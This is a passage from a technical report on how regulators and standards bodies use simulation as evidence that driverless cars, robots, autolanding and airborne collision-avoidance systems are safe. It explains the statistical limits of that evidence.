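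The regulation also requires the manufacturer to show that introducing the system will not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. A footnote gives an indicative goal for overall risk of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. At 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, less than half the rate Kalra and Paddock used for American drivers.

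Showing this with driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, by the rule of three. That is about 750 million miles at 25 mph, nearly three times what Waymo's fleet had driven by June 2026. The scenario requirement is even harder to test by driving. If the risk were spread evenly over 100 kinds of scenario, each would have a limit of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, and testing one limit directly would take 3 billion hours.

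No manufacturer can collect that evidence before approval, so any estimate of the rate must rely partly on simulation or other indirect arguments. The regulation permits this but doesn't explain how to do it. None of its example validation measures would test whether crashes happen as often in the simulator as on the road.

It does require the manufacturer to report every year on safety in service and show that the results are consistent with what it predicted before approval. This is a weak check on deaths, because the EU limits most driverless vehicle types to 1,500 registrations a year. If 1,500 vehicles each ran for 12 hours a day, they would cover about 6.6 million hours in a year. Even if their death rate were three times the indicative figure, there would be a 14% chance of no deaths that year. Injuries and airbag deployments, which manufacturers must also report, would reveal a problem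 sooner.

In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the 1,500-car limit for one use, cars that park themselves in a car park. These cars may not exceed 30 km/h while doing so, and they must avoid every collision with anyone or anything in their path, however little warning they have. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria. The amendment did not change the credibility assessment.

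### The UN rules of 2026, and the United States and Britain

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the World Forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The rules come in two sets because countries belong to two treaties. Draft UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as EU members. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will become law unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months. The other set is a global technical regulation, which also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

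The minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe both texts as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also contrasts this approach with explicit performance metrics. A manufacturer could therefore include a simulated crash rate in its safety case, and the assessor would have to judge whether the argument for that rate was good enough.

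According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, manufacturers have to show that their track and road tests, as well as their simulators, are credible. This is sensible, since part of the mismatch between simulation and reality at GoMentum came from a dummy that a person had to start by hand.

Governments were still working out the details in 2026. A June proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulator. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission also proposed guidance that would let assessors use simulation for some of their own confirmatory tests, if the tests were within the simulator's scope. This could save a great deal of track time, but if assessors use the manufacturer's simulator, their tests will repeat any error in it. A separate UN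 workshop discussed simulation as an optional alternative to physical tests in other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the questions the workshop left open.

The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, supports the UN rules. But its advocacy director describes them in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

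The United States has no equivalent of European approval. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which mainly cover equipment such as brakes and lights. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), which asked for public comments on the UN text in January, explained that after a vote in favour, each country is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of the regulation, or to give written reasons if it decides it cannot. The vote therefore did not oblige American companies to submit simulation evidence.

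Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter standard than matching the average driver. The Act does not specify how much of the evidence may come from simulation. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

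### Euro NCAP's numerical test of a simulator

One organisation has published a numerical rule for deciding whether a simulator is accurate enough. Euro NCAP gives new cars safety ratings, partly by testing their automatic emergency braking. For tests from January 2026, Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) lets carmakers predict many of the results by simulation:

1. The carmaker compares its simulator with its own physical tests.
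2. It simulates a grid of test cases, which vary such things as speed and the point of impact, and submits its predictions.
3. Euro NCAP picks some of the cases at random and runs them on a track.
4. A program compares the simulated and physical results. At least 75% of the checks in each group of scenarios must agree, or Euro NCAP rejects the simulations for that group. The carmaker may then be able to simulate again.

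The comparison has two parts. An ISO score compares the shape of the two deceleration curves on a scale from 0 to 1, and must reach 0.5. ISO's own grading scale classes anything up to 0.58 as poor. For standard test conditions, Euro NCAP also limits the differences in a few key quantities. The numbers are provisional, and they apply to matching test runs, so two runs can agree closely and still end differently. Here is an invented example in which a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 50 km/h:

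| Quantity | Simulation | Track | Difference | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision when braking starts | 1.03 s | 1.00 s | 0.03 s | 0.2 s |
| Remaining distance | 0.4 m | 0 m | 0.4 m | 1.0 m |
| Impact speed | 0 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 1.0 m/s |

The car stops in time in simulation but hits the other vehicle at 0.8 metres per second on the track, and every difference between the two results is still within tolerance. A bump at that speed is harmless, so the tolerance is reasonable for a safety rating, but it would not be suitable for counting collisions.

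The 75% threshold measures how often a simulator comes close to reality in standard tests. Those test cases are not weighted by how often they occur on the road, so the threshold does not measure how often the car fails there. It is also imprecise. If Euro NCAP ran eight checks in a group, six would have to agree, and a simulator that was close enough in only 60% of all the cases would still have a 32% chance of passing.

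The protocol also lets carmakers assume "perfect perception", meaning that the simulated sensors always recognise objects in their field of view. Such a simulation cannot predict that the real car will fail to detect a pedestrian. A random track test might reveal the failure, but the protocol allows a quarter of these checks to disagree with the simulation.

Even so, this is a better test than most that driverless-car companies have published, because carmakers have to submit their predictions before they know which cases Euro NCAP will check. Driverless-car regulators could use the same procedure with scenarios in which the controller nearly failed.

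### Simulation as part of a safety case

Industry standards for automated driving treat simulation as one part of a wider safety argument. UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for autonomous products but does not specify a test mileage or failure rate. A developer can use simulation to support almost any claim, including one about a failure rate, but has to argue that the simulator is valid for that claim.

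UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that can show that an assumption in the safety case is wrong. Suppose a developer assumes in its simulations that the car fails to detect a pedestrian in at most one of every 10,000 encounters. If the developer then measures three such failures per 10,000 encounters in the fleet, it knows that the predicted crash rate is no longer justified, even if nobody has been hurt.

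ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera mistaking a pale lorry for the sky. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios and then have to show that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. Simulation helps greatly with the known scenarios but less with the unknown ones, which the simulator may also leave out. The standard allows developers to set a numerical target for the remaining risk, but they need evidence besides simulation to show that they have met it.

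ISO 34502 gives guidance on testing by scenario. According to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, it applies to limited-access highways and excludes misuse, cybersecurity and the design of controls and displays. Developers work out the range of situations they can reasonably foresee, partly from traffic measurements, and test whether the system avoids the crashes a competent and careful driver would avoid. This gives a pass or fail for each scenario, not an overall crash rate. If the tested range covers 99.9% of cut-ins and a car meets ten an hour, the car will meet a cut-in outside that range about every 100 hours.

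Waymo's own release process similarly treats simulation, including the simulated tests that it checks on a track, as one input among several. Its *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve criteria that it applies before safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new vehicle models. They include both measurements and qualitative judgements, because the company thinks that no single metric or method can establish safety. An internal safety board checks that the remaining risk is within targets set beforehand, and Waymo later uses data from the fleet to check its predictions.

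Combining evidence this way is sound in principle, because one method may catch a failure that another misses. But outsiders can't check the predictions, because the announcement doesn't give the risk targets or the predicted rates. If Waymo applied the criteria to its August 2025 release, the criteria did not prevent the school-bus violations.

### Robot standards

Industrial robot standards largely avoid the need to estimate how often an AI controller fails. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, requires a risk assessment and protective measures such as fences, sensors that stop the arm when someone approaches, and limits on speed and force. Where people and robots share a space, the accompanying guidance gives force limits for each part of the body. For example, a robot that clamps someone's hand should press with no more than 140 newtons. Engineers check this by measuring the force on the real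 machine. They can use simulation to plan the layout and decide which contacts to measure.

Robot safety functions must meet a required failure rate, commonly between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Engineers calculate this mainly from component data and the circuit design. The rate covers protective equipment, such as the circuit that stops a robot arm when someone opens a gate, but not the learned software that plans the arm's movements. If the circuit works, the arm stops regardless of what the software is doing. This is a strong argument for the safety of an arm inside a fence, but a weak one for a humanoid carrying boiling water through a kitchen, where the danger comes from the task itself and a sudden stop may cause a fall.

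| Rule or standard | Simulation in pass/fail tests | Simulation as evidence of a real failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes, alongside compulsory physical tests | Permitted, but with no method for validating the rate |
| UN rules of 2026 | Yes, with evidence of credibility | Possible within a safety case |
| Euro NCAP | Yes, if 75% of random checks agree | No |
| UL 4600 | Yes, if the developer justifies the simulator | Yes, on the same condition |
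| ISO 21448 | Yes, mainly for known hazards | Possible, but weak for unknown hazards |
| ISO 34502 | Yes, for foreseeable highway scenarios | No overall rate |
| ISO 10218 | As an aid to planning physical checks | No |

### Automatic landing

Airliners can land themselves in thick fog. The autopilot follows a radio beam to the runway and raises the nose just before touchdown. Manufacturers have long used simulation to show that automatic landing systems, which use conventional control rather than learned software, meet a very low failure rate.

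The American and European aviation authorities, the FAA and EASA, set nearly the same limits. The FAA's are in its Advisory Circular 120-28D, and EASA's are in its specifications for all-weather operations. On average, each of these events may happen in no more than about one landing in a million:

- The aircraft touches down less than 60 metres beyond the start of the runway.
- It touches down too far along, which means beyond 823 metres for the FAA and 900 metres for EASA.
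- Its outer wheels touch down more than 21 metres from the centreline of a 45-metre-wide runway.

"On average" means that wind, weight and other conditions vary as they would in service. EASA also requires a check with one condition held at its worst permitted value while the others vary. The limit for that check is one in 100,000.

To estimate these probabilities, engineers simulate a very large number of landings. They draw the aircraft's weight, the errors in the radio beam, the slope of the runway and the wind from set distributions. The FAA's circular includes a wind model that describes how often different wind speeds occur at landing, how turbulent the air is and how the wind changes with height. The manufacturer then flies real approaches in a range of conditions and compares the touchdown points and other measurements with the simulated ones.

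The flight tests could not establish the failure rate by themselves. If a manufacturer flew 100 test landings, all within the limits, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3%, or 30,000 times the permitted rate. But engineers can also measure where the wheels came down on each landing. Suppose the outer wheels are 6 metres from the middle of the aircraft, so the middle can be up to 15 metres off the centreline. If the sideways errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the aircraft meets the permitted rate when their standard deviation is at most 3.07 metres. Measuring a standard deviation takes far fewer landings than observing a failure.

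As in the wind example, a small error in the standard deviation greatly changes the estimated failure rate. With 100 landings, the measured standard deviation is uncertain by about 7%. If the true value were 7% higher than 3.07 metres, the failure rate would be about five in a million instead of one. Aviation authorities accept the result because they also trust the physics of the model, which engineers can check against many flight measurements besides the touchdown point.

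The one-in-a-million limits apply to equipment working normally. Manufacturers analyse breakdowns separately and develop the software under strict rules, so they don't have to use the landing simulations to show that the software has no serious faults.

Even here, a condition outside the model can cause an accident. In November 2011 a Boeing 777 ran off the runway in Munich after an automatic landing, because a departing aircraft had disturbed the radio beam guiding it. Nobody was hurt. In fog, air traffic controllers leave more space between aircraft to prevent such interference, but this crew landed automatically in weather that did not require the extra space. The simulated rate was valid only while controllers kept real conditions within the model's assumptions.

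### Avoiding collisions in the air

Airliners carry a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is likely. Real collisions are far too rare to test the system on, so engineers use an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they come close to each other. MIT Lincoln Laboratory built such models from months of American radar recordings. Engineers can use them to generate millions of encounters with a realistic mix of speeds, turns and climbs.

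They run each encounter twice, with and without the system, and count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The result is a risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it)

International standards require an aircraft's collision avoidance system to reduce expected collisions to at most 18% of the number without it if the other aircraft has no such system, and to at most 4% if both aircraft have one and both respond. Authorities accept simulation as evidence that a system meets these limits. Some of the simulation model's errors cancel out because each limit is a ratio of collisions with and without the system, much as they do in a comparison of two software releases.

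To turn the risk ratio into a rate per flight hour, engineers also need to know how often encounters happen, which they can measure by radar. If an aircraft had one encounter per 10,000 hours and 1% of encounters led to a near collision without the system, the near-collision rate would be 10⁻⁶ per hour. A system with a risk ratio of 0.18 would reduce it to 1.8 × 10⁻⁷.

The calculation depends on how pilots respond. The standard model assumes they follow the instruction after about five seconds. On 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo plane were on a collision course over Überlingen in Germany. The system instructed the passenger jet to climb and the cargo plane to descend, but an air traffic controller told the passenger jet's crew to descend, and they did. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board. A simulation in which every pilot follows the system's instructions would have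 shown the two aircraft passing safely.

### Which conditions driving, robots and grids share

Both aviation tasks are narrow, and engineers have measured how often the relevant conditions occur. Other controllers meet these conditions only in part:

| Condition | Automatic landing | Avoiding air collisions | Driving | Robots | Power grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Yes | Yes | Only for uses such as self-parking | In a fixed work cell | For single tasks such as voltage control |
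| Measured exposure | Wind records | Radar records | Good for common situations, poor for rare ones | Seldom | Good for demand and single faults, poor for cascades |
| Few reactions from others | Yes | Usually one other crew with set procedures | No | Only if people stay away | No, because relays and other plants respond |
| Routine operation shows how close failure is | Yes, at every touchdown | Yes, in close encounters | For near misses, but not for undetected hazards | Only if someone measures contact forces | For voltage and frequency, but not for hidden relay settings |

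Self-parking comes closest among the driving tasks. At 30 km/h a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops within about 6 metres, and an operator can control who enters the car park and how it is lit. A driverless taxi has a much wider task, and other drivers and pedestrians change their behaviour in response to it. For grid controllers, the physics is well understood and detailed recordings exist, but the planners' models left out the settings that caused the losses in South Australia and California.

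Evidence about automatic landing also stays valid for longer, because its software changes much less often than a driverless taxi's.

Some of the gap comes from differences in the rules rather than in the task. The FAA gives every manufacturer a wind model, so two companies that report a landing failure rate have assumed the same winds. The EU regulation gives speeds, braking rates and reaction times for its driving scenarios but not how often each scenario occurs, so each manufacturer has to make its own estimate of how often a pedestrian steps out or a car cuts in.
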